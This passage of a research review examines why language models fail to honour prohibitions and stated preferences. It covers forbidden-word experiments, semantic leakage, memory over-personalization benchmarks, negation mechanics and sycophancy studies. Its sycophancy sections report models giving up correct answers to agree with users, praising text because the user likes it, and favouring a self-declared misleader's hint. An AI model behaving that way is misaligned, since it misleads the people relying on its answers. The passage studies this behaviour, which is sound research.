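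The attention pattern appears in nine out of ten failures, but it is slightly more common in successes. Knowing that a prompt shows the pattern therefore barely changes the estimated chance of failure from the overall rate of 25%. A rise in the word's probability is a better predictor because it roughly doubles the failure rate, though the model still obeyed in 59% of the cases where the instruction had made the word more likely.

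Attention to the forbidden word needn't be a bad sign, because the model has to read the word to know what to avoid. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested three small models on sentences that contained one name twice and had to be continued with a different name. In each model, the attention head that did most to favor the correct name over the repeated one attended strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name (average attention of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53) and helped to suppress it. Nobody had forbidden the name, but the result shows that a head's attention to a word can help make that word less likely.

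Missing baselines are a wider problem in interpretability research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should also run their methods on networks with random weights, because probes and other tools often find plausible patterns there too. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon was shown pictures of people in social situations, and the usual statistics found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. Rana's comparison with successes addresses a narrower question but guards against the same kind of mistake.

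### Other corrections to the study

Rana corrected several errors besides the missing base rate. The original code applied the final normalization twice at the last layer, which distorted the readings there. In the patching experiment, it reused a saved state that earlier patches had already changed. The prompts lacked the chat template, the formatting that tells the model which text is the user's message. When the code processed several prompts at once, it didn't pad the shorter ones on the left, so filler could come between a prompt and its answer. The confidence intervals treated answers to the same prompt as independent, which usually makes results look more certain than they are. The paper also described a filter that removed prompts with a semantic pressure below 0.2, but the code never applied it.

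Rana reran every experiment. Violations still rose with pressure, from 5% in the lowest range to 44% in the highest, compared with 9% and 46% in the first version. The internal findings changed much more. In the first version, swaps in the early layers lowered the forbidden word's probability by 10 to 22 percentage points, but this effect disappeared after the correction. The second version also reversed the finding that attention in the last layer suppressed the word more strongly in failures than in successes.

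### What the comparison of failures and successes can explain

The corrected study is still limited because Rana sorted prompts by outcome before comparing the groups. Among prompts of similar pressure, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. This difference explains little because it nearly restates the outcome. If two words both start at 90% and only one ends up as the answer, the instruction must have lowered that word's probability by less.

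The same problem affects the account of the late layers. Some part of the network must give the forbidden word a higher score in failures, or they wouldn't be failures. The measurements show which part does this, but not why it happens with some prompts and not with others of equal pressure. A stronger test would be to weaken the feed-forward push in prompts that fail, then check whether the model obeys and whether the same change leaves ordinary answers intact.

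The task also makes prohibitions unusually hard to follow. When the forbidden word is the only correct answer, the model can obey only by giving a wrong answer, finding an awkward substitute or declining to answer, whereas people who forbid a word usually leave the model other good ways to respond. Failures may therefore reflect a preference for correct answers as much as the high probability of the forbidden word.

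### Other models and longer answers

The party game Taboo is such a case. Players describe a word for others to guess, but they can't use any of the closely related words listed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 Italian Taboo cards and asked for descriptions of up to 30 words. Their baseline prompt named the word to describe but none of the forbidden words, so it is a true silent baseline.

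Google's Gemma 3 4B used a forbidden word in 52.1% of descriptions without the prohibition and 2.6% with it, a mention effect of −49.5 points. In GPT-OSS-20B, the prohibition cut the rate from 55.2% to 16.0% with reasoning off and from 45.9% to 1.0% with reasoning on. The reasoning runs also used a setting that penalizes repeated words, which may have helped if it applied to words in the prompt. Gemma is smaller than Rana's model, so its better results here are probably due more to the task than to the model. It is easier to describe a carpenter without using "wood" than to answer a question about France's capital without using "Paris".

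Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the forbidden words without naming them by steering Gemma's activations away from directions associated with those words. Gemma still used a forbidden word in 31.4% of descriptions. Naming the words in an instruction worked far better, which would be surprising if naming them were the main cause of failure.

Larger and newer models usually obey a ban on a single word. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on 36 types of instruction that a program can check. Given a single instruction, the models complied 98% of the time when it was to avoid a particular word, but only 47% of the time when it was to avoid a fairly common letter. This fits the override view, since almost every sentence would normally contain a common letter, while most words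 are easy to leave out. But models process tokens rather than letters, so they may also have trouble telling which words contain the letter. The study also didn't measure how often the forbidden words appeared when the prompt didn't mention them, and some might never have appeared anyway.

The pattern extends beyond single words. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed more than 99% of programming rules that matched their default habits, but compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that conflicted with those habits. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known math problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Reasoning models often overrode the new conditions and reasoned as if the problem were unchanged.

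Training can also create a strong expectation by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. The habit had then spread to answers without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction works, but it publishes a command that removes the instruction, so users can compare answers with and without it.

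## The view that models treat whatever a user mentions as relevant

The relevance view holds that models usually register what a user says about something but are poor at judging whether it matters to the request. People seldom mention things without a reason, so a system trained on human writing and human approval learns to use whatever the prompt contains. This causes problems when a detail is irrelevant, or when an assistant adds stored facts about the user to every prompt.

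Suppose a user once told an assistant "I can't stand anchovies" and now asks for a birthday cake. Under the relevance view, the model won't put anchovies in the cake, but it may describe the cake as anchovy-free or suggest a party menu without any fish. In the three-condition test, the mention effect on anchovies would be zero or negative, but the remark would still distort other parts of the answer. The relevance and association views differ most in their predictions about stance. If association drives the answer, liking and disliking a thing should have similar effects, whereas a model that overrates relevance should respond differently to each.

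### Semantic leakage

OpenAI's GPT-4o continued the text "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, meaning that an irrelevant part of the prompt influences the answer through association. They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant concept, such as "He works as a".

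To measure leakage, they used embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each pair of answers they computed

$$\text{leak} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{test answer}) > \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{control answer}) \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

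and averaged the results into a leak rate. If mentioning yellow had no effect, each answer would be closer to "yellow" equally often, and the rate would be 50%.

All 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from the Llama family, leaked, with leak rates between 67% and 78% on one similarity measure and between 61% and 86% on the other two. For one of the Llama models, judgments by people who didn't know the experiment's purpose gave a rate of 67%, a little below the automatic figures. If every leaked answer is closer to the concept and the others split evenly, a leak rate of 75% means that half of the answers leaked, not three quarters.

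Some of these answers are reasonable. A person asked to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a" might also treat the first sentence as a clue, because it has no other obvious purpose. Other answers are harder to defend. Told that a woman "got cold feet" before speaking, GPT-4o guessed that she hurt her ankle the next day. The literal meaning of an idiom isn't relevant on any sensible reading, so word association must cause at least some of the leakage.

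Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than the untuned versions. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 70% to 78% on the first measure. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific answers over generic ones, which gives details from the prompt more chances to appear. The increase fits the relevance view better than pure association, since Liu and Chu found that tuning barely changed contextual entrainment. But the two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

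A prompt's emotional tone can also leak into the answer. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting the Teardrops?* (Kopru, Mashal and colleagues, 2025) found that models produce emotionally charged language unrelated to the content of the prompt, and that negative sentiment causes more of it than positive sentiment. Larger models in the same family leaked less, but instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem. A complaint about anchovies could make an answer's tone more negative even if the model handles the complaint correctly.

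The yellow experiment can't show whether stance matters, because it compares a prompt saying the man likes yellow with one that doesn't mention yellow. A version that begins "He hates yellow" would help distinguish the views. If the model still said he drove a school bus, association would be the better explanation.

### Facts that an assistant remembers about the user

Many assistants save facts about their users and insert them into later prompts. The user may have mentioned these facts months ago, so they are much less likely to matter than something in the current message. Over-personalization means using a remembered fact where it doesn't belong.

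*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 users. In 418 of them, the stored facts are irrelevant to the question, as when someone who often discusses cooking asks about HTTP, the protocol browsers use to load web pages. Another 882 test whether a model keeps giving similar answers to different questions about the same interest. The remaining 400 test sycophancy, including whether the model accepts false claims, agrees that it remembers things that never happened, or takes the user's side in moral disputes.

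Adding a memory system lowered the overall score of each of the six models by 26% to 61%. On wholly unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the system. The near-perfect score without memory is unsurprising because the model knew nothing about the user to bring up. The drop shows that models often use facts they should leave alone, but any use of those facts would have lowered the score.

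Hu and colleagues also found that models gave each token of the memories more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. They treat this as a cause of over-personalization. Rana's corrected study is a reason for caution, because high attention to a forbidden word was just as common when the model avoided the word. The attention ratio would be more informative if it were compared with the ratio for answers that used memories well. The software that selects memories also contributed to the problem, because it often retrieved entries unrelated to the question.

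*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using a new benchmark called PRISK. It tests 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, under four conditions: no information about the user; a profile with ten attributes, such as age, health and preferences; excerpts from past conversations; and both the profile and the excerpts. When models received both, average scores out of 100 fell by 45.9 points for avoiding irrelevant personal details, 41.7 for including options useful to the user and 61.7 for resisting sycophancy.

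The profile caused most of the failures. With the profile alone, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97 for avoiding irrelevant details, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11. With past conversations alone, every model scored about 85 or higher. One likely reason is that a separate step first checked whether each question needed the past conversations, so the model often didn't have to.

Wang and colleagues then reversed the preferences in the profiles, for example from favoring one option to favoring its rival. This switched 94.8% of the responses to the opposite side. The switch could mean that models follow the user's stance closely. It could also come from association if each profile named only the favored option, because the reversal would then have changed which option the prompt mentioned. A cleaner test would name both options in both profiles and change only which one the user prefers.

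Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *When Personalization Misleads* that personalized models sometimes answer factual questions in line with a user's history instead of the truth. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) point out in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that most evaluations of personalization use synthetic data, so it is unclear how well the systems work for real users.

### Deciding whether a preference applies

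A model can fail these tests because it can't tell which facts matter, or because it can tell but uses all of them anyway. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, examine the first possibility. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers say no more than they need to and rely on listeners to fill the gaps. To fill them well, an assistant should weigh possible intentions by

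$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m),$$

where $i$ is what the user wants, $q$ is the request and $m$ is what the assistant remembers. The last factor is how likely someone with those preferences is to want $i$. The first is how likely that person would be to phrase the request this way if they did.

For example, suppose someone who loves music with a strong beat asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that considers only the stored preference will recommend fast tracks, which is a mistake because a person who wanted those would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping.

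The RPEval benchmark has 953 test cases in which a model must decide whether to ignore a preference, use it alongside general suggestions or let it determine the answer. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing among three options would give about 33%, so most of the models were strongly biased towards using the preference, even though the prompt told them to consider whether it applied.

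Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The three large models fit that pattern, but the smallest model did worst of all. PRISK shows the opposite trend within the Qwen3 family, where scores for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 47 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 60 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

They attribute the failures partly to the tendency Niu and colleagues described, in which models favor words that appear in the context. When a user wanted a gift for a cat, words such as "reunion" and "lively" from an unrelated preference became more likely. The association and relevance views may therefore be compatible, since association could make these words more likely and a model that judges relevance poorly could fail to correct for it.

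Asking the model to reason about the user's intention helped. For each possible intention, the proposed method has the model predict how the user would have phrased the request and compare that with the actual wording. It also ranks the intentions by how plausible they are given the stored preferences, then picks the one with the best combined rank. In cases with several preferences, the model handled every preference correctly only 24% of the time, up from 7% with the best simpler prompt.

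### Following preferences and over-applying them

Messages to third parties offer a clearer test, because a preference that suits the user may be wrong for the recipient. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines ten user profiles with 39 formal writing tasks, such as asking a court clerk for more time or explaining a tax discrepancy. Each profile contains about 150 facts, including five preferences about things like tone, formatting, emojis or a nickname. Pairing each preference with each task gives 1,950 decisions about whether a preference should appear in the message. Three annotators labeled the preferences, and the benchmark includes only those on which all three agreed.

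The failures were conspicuous, such as a letter to an insurance agent that opened with "It's Rambo here!" because the user liked that nickname. All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the results.

The table shows the results for the four models that Yoon and colleagues also tested with an instruction to apply preferences only where they suit the task. The last column gives the rate of misapplied preferences with that instruction.

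| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

Yoon and colleagues report that models that apply suitable preferences more often also apply unsuitable ones more often. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rates of both, and the much older Mistral 7B had the lowest, at 50% for suitable preferences and 38% for unsuitable ones. They conclude that models apply all preferences more or less strongly together and treat them as rules for every situation.

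Across the ten models, however, this relationship depends almost entirely on Mistral 7B. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.5 with that model and below 0.1 without it. Six models applied between 86% and 89% of suitable preferences, but between 41% and 86% of unsuitable ones. A model can therefore follow preferences well without over-applying them as much as Gemini did.

Comparisons within a model are better evidence for the claim. In two model families, turning on reasoning raised both rates and also improved scores on a general instruction-following test. Reasoning seems to have made the models carry out preferences more thoroughly but not more selectively. With the extra instruction, though, Qwen3 235B did better on both measures with reasoning than without it.

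The instruction cut misapplication substantially in all four models in the table, and reduced their use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points. These models could evidently judge many of the cases but did not do so by default. Similarly, in PRISK, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91 when it first had to consider whether the stored information was necessary. The models in RPEval did badly despite a reminder, perhaps because RPEval's everyday requests are more ambiguous than a letter to a court.

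Some of the failures in BenchPreS may also have a less damaging explanation. A stored note that the user "prefers a humorous tone" resembles a standing instruction about how to write. A model that follows it in a letter to a bank may have applied the instruction too broadly, rather than treated jokes as relevant to a loan.

### Answers that a user suggests, doubts or rejects

The memory benchmarks mostly compare a preference with no preference, whereas research on sycophancy varies the user's stance more directly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants on factual questions with and without a user's opinion. The user suggested the correct answer, doubted the correct answer or suggested a wrong one, each time adding "but I'm really not sure". Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most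 and GPT-4 least.

Two of those prompts name the same correct answer but express opposite attitudes toward it, so comparing them tests the effect of stance. The wrong-answer prompt both introduces a new answer and endorses it, so its effect could come from the mention, the endorsement or both.

Another experiment in the same study asked assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and math solutions. Compared with when the user expressed no opinion, the assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it and criticized it more when the user claimed to dislike it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a 2026 study that reuses the test, also finds more positive feedback when users say they like the text. These results show a clear effect of stance, but they can't measure the effect of a mention because every prompt includes the text.

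Later sycophancy tests often don't separate mentioning an answer from endorsing it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. That prompt both names an answer and endorses it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies a related flaw in SycEval, a widely used sycophancy benchmark. In one condition the user objects without naming an alternative, and in the other the user names an answer before the model has replied. Any difference in results may therefore come from the naming as well as the timing. To make the comparison fairer, the study adds a version of the objection that names an answer.

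The most direct test of approval, doubt and rejection comes from Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions and added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". For each question they sampled up to 500 answers with the hint and 500 without it, then measured the change in log-odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

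where $p$ is the probability of choosing X. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average. For an answer that starts at 25%, a rise of 2 means a new probability of about 71%.

When the hint instead quoted a professor as ruling the answer out, with "the answer is not (X)", that answer's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. An answer that started at 25% would fall to about 1.5% in Qwen and 7% in Gemma. Both versions of the hint name the same option, so the models responded to what the hint claimed about it. If naming the option again raised its odds at all, the rejection lowered them by more.

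Less direct forms of doubt did not have this effect. Guo and colleagues described a predictor that gives the right answer with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. A model that believed this description should change its log-odds by

$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At $r = 25\%$, the predictor is no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. Below that, the hint should make the named answer less likely, and a predictor that is never right rules the answer out. Yet both models raised the probability of the named answer even when the predictor's accuracy was given as zero. They also slightly favoured an answer suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", by about 0.44 in log-odds, which would take an answer from 25% to 34%.

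This pattern fits the relevance view. Hints in a prompt are normally there to help, and the models seem to give them some weight even after learning that the source is useless. Contextual entrainment could also produce a small rise. All four options appear in the question, so the baseline already mentions X and the experiment can't measure the effect of mentioning it for the first time. The models are also very small, and larger ones may be better at working out what a hint from a liar implies.

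Training may cause this habit. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on artificial questions and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, but followed the informative source more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models were trained as assistants and present in every version afterwards.

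In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) tested larger models, keeping the mentioned items the same and changing only what the models were told about their status. Three open models tried to improve another AI system by repeatedly choosing from 40 possible edits, and they often proposed edits that had already failed. Telling the models that the listed edits were already in use or had been tried and rejected made repeats 16 percentage points less common than giving them a neutral list of the same edits. Adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered the rate by a further 5 points, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

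The rejected edits were the models' own earlier choices, and the models still favored them when Chen and colleagues removed the history of attempts. Removing it came close to creating a silent baseline, although the catalog still listed every edit. Two models were less likely to repeat failed edits with the ordinary history than without it, and the third was more likely to. Much of the repetition therefore reflects choices the models would have made anyway, as the override view predicts.

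None of these experiments compares approval, doubt, rejection and silence about the same item. Together they show that a plain rejection usually changes the answer in the intended direction, while a warning that requires an inference often does not.

### When a rejected mention should affect the answer

A dislike also helps a model decide what to offer instead. Someone who refuses anchovies may not want sardines either, but may still want something salty, such as olives. An answer that changes in these ways uses the mention well. A test that counted every effect of the mention as an error would give a perfect score to a model that ignored the mention.

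Measures that reduced over-personalization in OP-Bench by up to 20% also reduced performance on a separate test of useful memory by up to 8.5%. Wang and colleagues note that some behavior PRISK penalizes may be welcome in other settings. For example, users of a companionship app may want it to adapt its tone to their emotions. The case for using stored information that the current request doesn't mention is even stronger when that information is a boundary, such as a food allergy.

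Even a relevant preference can have too much influence. PRISK includes requests for advice that have many good answers. A language model identified which options would be useful to each simulated user, and human annotators checked a sample of its choices. Models included 71% to 87% of those options without a profile, but only 34% to 53% with one. Shorter lists score lower on this measure, so some of the drop may reflect a deliberate choice to recommend fewer options. But the missing options suited that user, so the profile had narrowed the advice more than the user's preferences required.

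The appropriate response to "no anchovies" depends on the request. A pasta recipe should leave out anchovies and may reasonably change other ingredients to make up for them, while a birthday cake recipe should stay the same. An experimenter can test for over-personalization by requesting both recipes with and without "no anchovies" and checking whether the cake recipe changes.

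## Whether models understand negation and how the network computes it

The three views first differ on whether a model combines "no" and "anchovies" into a single meaning, something like "not anchovies". If it doesn't, a refusal is little more than an ordinary mention, and the word's presence must outweigh the user's refusal. If it does, the mention may still make anchovies more likely to appear in the answer, but the refusal can counteract that effect.

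### Early models that completed plain and negated sentences alike

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave early language models fill-in-the-blank sentences with and without a negation. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model trained to fill gaps in text, completed "Birds can ___" with "fly" at a probability of about 61%, and completed "Birds cannot ___" with the same word at about 74%. Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT Is Not* (2020) reported a similar weakness using much smaller sets of sentences (72 and 16, compared with Kassner and Schütze's 42,867).

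They concluded that such models do not distinguish plain from negated sentences, but the results for BERT are less extreme. In the largest group, with 20,006 facts, BERT-large gave the same top answer to the plain and negated versions 45% of the time, so adding "not" changed its answer in slightly more than half of cases. One version of ELMo, an older design, gave the same answer 89% of the time.

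Adding a word before the prompt affected BERT more reliably than negating it did. When the prompt was "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT's top answer became "talk". In the same large group of questions, BERT-large failed on 60% of those it had previously answered correctly when a plausible wrong answer was put in front, and on 22% when a random word was. These results are close to what the association view predicts.

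BERT could learn negation with the right training. Kassner and Schütze trained a new copy on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It recalled about 90% of the facts it had seen but was right only about 20% of the time when it had to infer a negated statement from a plain one or the reverse. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, it classified every unseen test sentence correctly.

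### Model size and language

For several years it was unclear whether larger models would handle negation better. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that they were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, unless they had been instruction-tuned. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) found that as models grew, accuracy on negated questions could fall, fall and then rise, or rise throughout, depending on the model family and the prompt. The paper suggests that the task combines two skills, knowing the answer and understanding the negation. A model that has only the first skill will pick the wrong option more reliably as its knowledge improves.

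*Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík et al., 2025) tests models on pairs of statements that differ only in a negation. In one example, a model reads that *Quay* premiered at a theater in New York City, then judges separately whether "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA" follow. Exactly one statement in each pair follows, so a model that handles negation well should be equally accurate on statements with and without the negation. The 2,600 pairs from the FEVER dataset use Wikipedia passages, and the 6,261 pairs from SNLI use short image captions. All of the pairs exist in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian.

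Negation lowered the accuracy of all nine open models. On the factual passages, the loss shrank from 28.0% in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) to 1.7% in Llama 70B and 1.9% in Mistral 123B. Averaged over both datasets, larger models lost less accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.867). But the trend was much weaker on the captions, where Llama lost 8.8% with 3 billion parameters, 11.0% with 8 billion and 8.0% with 70 billion. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that captions leave more unstated, so models rely on familiar patterns instead.

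The kind of text mattered more than the language. The three largest models lost between 1.8% (English) and 2.9% (Ukrainian) on the factual passages, and between 10.1% (English) and 13.6% (Czech) on the captions. Czech may be harder because its word order is flexible, because it can mark one negation on several words, or because the models were trained on less Czech.

### Current models keep "not" in translation but often ignore it in questions

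Recent models handle negation almost perfectly in some tasks. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) had six open models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters translate sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Nearly all the translations kept the negation. They then compared the models' activations on pairs such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence without "not", and used the average difference as a concept vector for negation.

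Adding this vector to the activations of a plain sentence usually made the translation negative, and subtracting it from those of a negated sentence usually removed the negation. A vector derived from English sentences worked in all four languages, adding negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removing it in 77% to 99%. Random vectors almost never worked. The models also did more than copy the word "not" from one language to another. In 44 cases they translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68% of those cases.

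Negation is much harder for models to handle in questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that kept negation in translation, had the highest rate.

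The models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident in the original answer, which fits the override view. However, people hardly ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a typing error and answer the question the user seems to have meant. The benchmark's quality checks removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions but deliberately kept odd ones. Confidence in "Madrid" would also make a typing error seem more likely, so the link with confidence fits both explanations.

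*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix, as in "unlikely", or as the word "not". The word "not" can also be ambiguous. For example, "not approved" may mean that someone refused approval or only that there is no record of approval. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), two frontier models defaulted to the same reading of "not" when the prompt left its meaning open.

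### Building a representation of "not X"

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "A city that is not the capital of Spain is ___". The word "not" can't favor any particular city by itself, because it can come before any description. The network has to combine it with "the capital of Spain". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, describe two ways it might do so:

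- Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of cities in general and then lowers Madrid's.
- Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not the capital of Spain", which directly raises the scores of cities such as Barcelona.

They tested six models of about 7 billion parameters that had no instruction tuning, using 648 pairs of prompts with the same form as the Spain sentence. In a typical pair, the right answer is "frog" for "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "dog" for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model counts as correct if it scores the right answer higher than the other one.

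They also checked whether "not" moves the scores in the right direction, even if it doesn't change which answer wins. With $z$ for a word's score before the softmax, the condition is

$$z_{\text{dog}}^{\text{not}} - z_{\text{frog}}^{\text{not}} \;>\; z_{\text{dog}}^{\text{indeed}} - z_{\text{frog}}^{\text{indeed}}.$$

| Model | Correct with "indeed" | Correct with "not" | "Not" moves scores the right way | Correct with "not", later attention disabled |
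|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models responded to the "not", even though their accuracy on the negated prompts was only around 50%. It moved the scores the right way in at least 95% of cases, and would have done so only about half the time if it had no systematic effect. But the movement was often too small to put "dog" ahead of "frog".

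Zhou and colleagues then traced the computation in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. In the Spain sentence, attention would first copy information about "not" to "Spain", the last word of the negated phrase. In their own prompts, a simple classifier applied to the activations at that position could detect almost perfectly by layer 4 whether the phrase was negated.

Attention in the middle layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To test this, Zhou and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to any token except itself and the first one, in a few layers at a time. In the 32-layer Llama model, blocking attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

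Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to see which words this attention favors. For "not gas" it favored "solid", for "not in Asia" it favored "America", and for "not located near the ocean" it favored "inland". They used a language model to judge the results. It identified such a word among the ten most favored in at least one middle layer for more than 80% of prompts, but identified words related to the negated concept among the ten least favored for only a little over 30%. They conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

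However, the comparison probably favors construction. "Not in Asia" covers most of the world, so a list of favored words is likely to include something that fits, while far fewer words relate specifically to Asia. The judge could also search nine layers, or about 90 words per prompt. Running the same search on the prompts with "indeed" would show how many of these matches occur without negation.

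In the last step, feed-forward networks in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the negated representation into specific answers. Zhou and colleagues examined these networks with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature favored "Windows". They found such interpretable features for 8 of the roughly 20 prompts they checked by hand.

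### Shortcut heads

If the network can represent "not an amphibian", something else must explain why it so often outputs "frog". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to shortcut heads, attention heads in the middle-to-late layers that promote words associated with the prompt regardless of the "not". In the Spain sentence, they would promote "Madrid" because it so often appears with "capital" and "Spain".

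Disabling attention at the final position from a certain layer onward raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points (last column of the table). The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network. Zhou and colleagues chose the layer that gave the highest accuracy on these same prompts, which somewhat exaggerates the gain. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so shortcut heads explain only some of the failures.

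The bias seems to arise early in training. In saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and leveled off. A model apparently learns to associate "amphibian" with "frog" before it learns how "not" should change its answer.

### Moving to another answer in the same category

Yoon and colleagues studied cases where negation does change a model's answer, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They swapped parts of the attention output between plain and negated prompts and measured how far each swap moved the model's preference from one prompt's answer toward the other's, as a percentage of the full gap. The "not" had little direct effect on the final position (1.3%). It first affected the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of" (15.1%), which then affected the final position (21.9%).

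Three changes follow in the Spain sentence:

- Heads that retrieve "Madrid" pay less attention to "Spain".
- Other heads pay more attention to words such as "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Neurons in the feed-forward networks favor a particular city, such as Paris.

To test whether these changes matter, Yoon and colleagues reset five attention heads and 256 neurons to the values they had in the plain question. Gemma then gave its original answer to the negated question 56% of the time. The resets closed 35.2% of the gap in preference, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen heads and neurons.

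In this process, the neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was, rather than specifically suppressing Madrid. A model that usually switches to Paris is therefore less likely to change its answer when the question is about France. Gemma changed its answer 53% of the time when its usual substitute differed from the original answer, but only 34% when they were the same.

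The two studies disagree somewhat about how much models rely on suppression to process negation. Yoon and colleagues describe the neurons as promoting alternatives, yet when they doubled the neurons' response to the negation, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06, so the alternative became more likely only relative to the original answer. This looks more like suppression than construction, although Zhou and colleagues used different models, prompts and methods.

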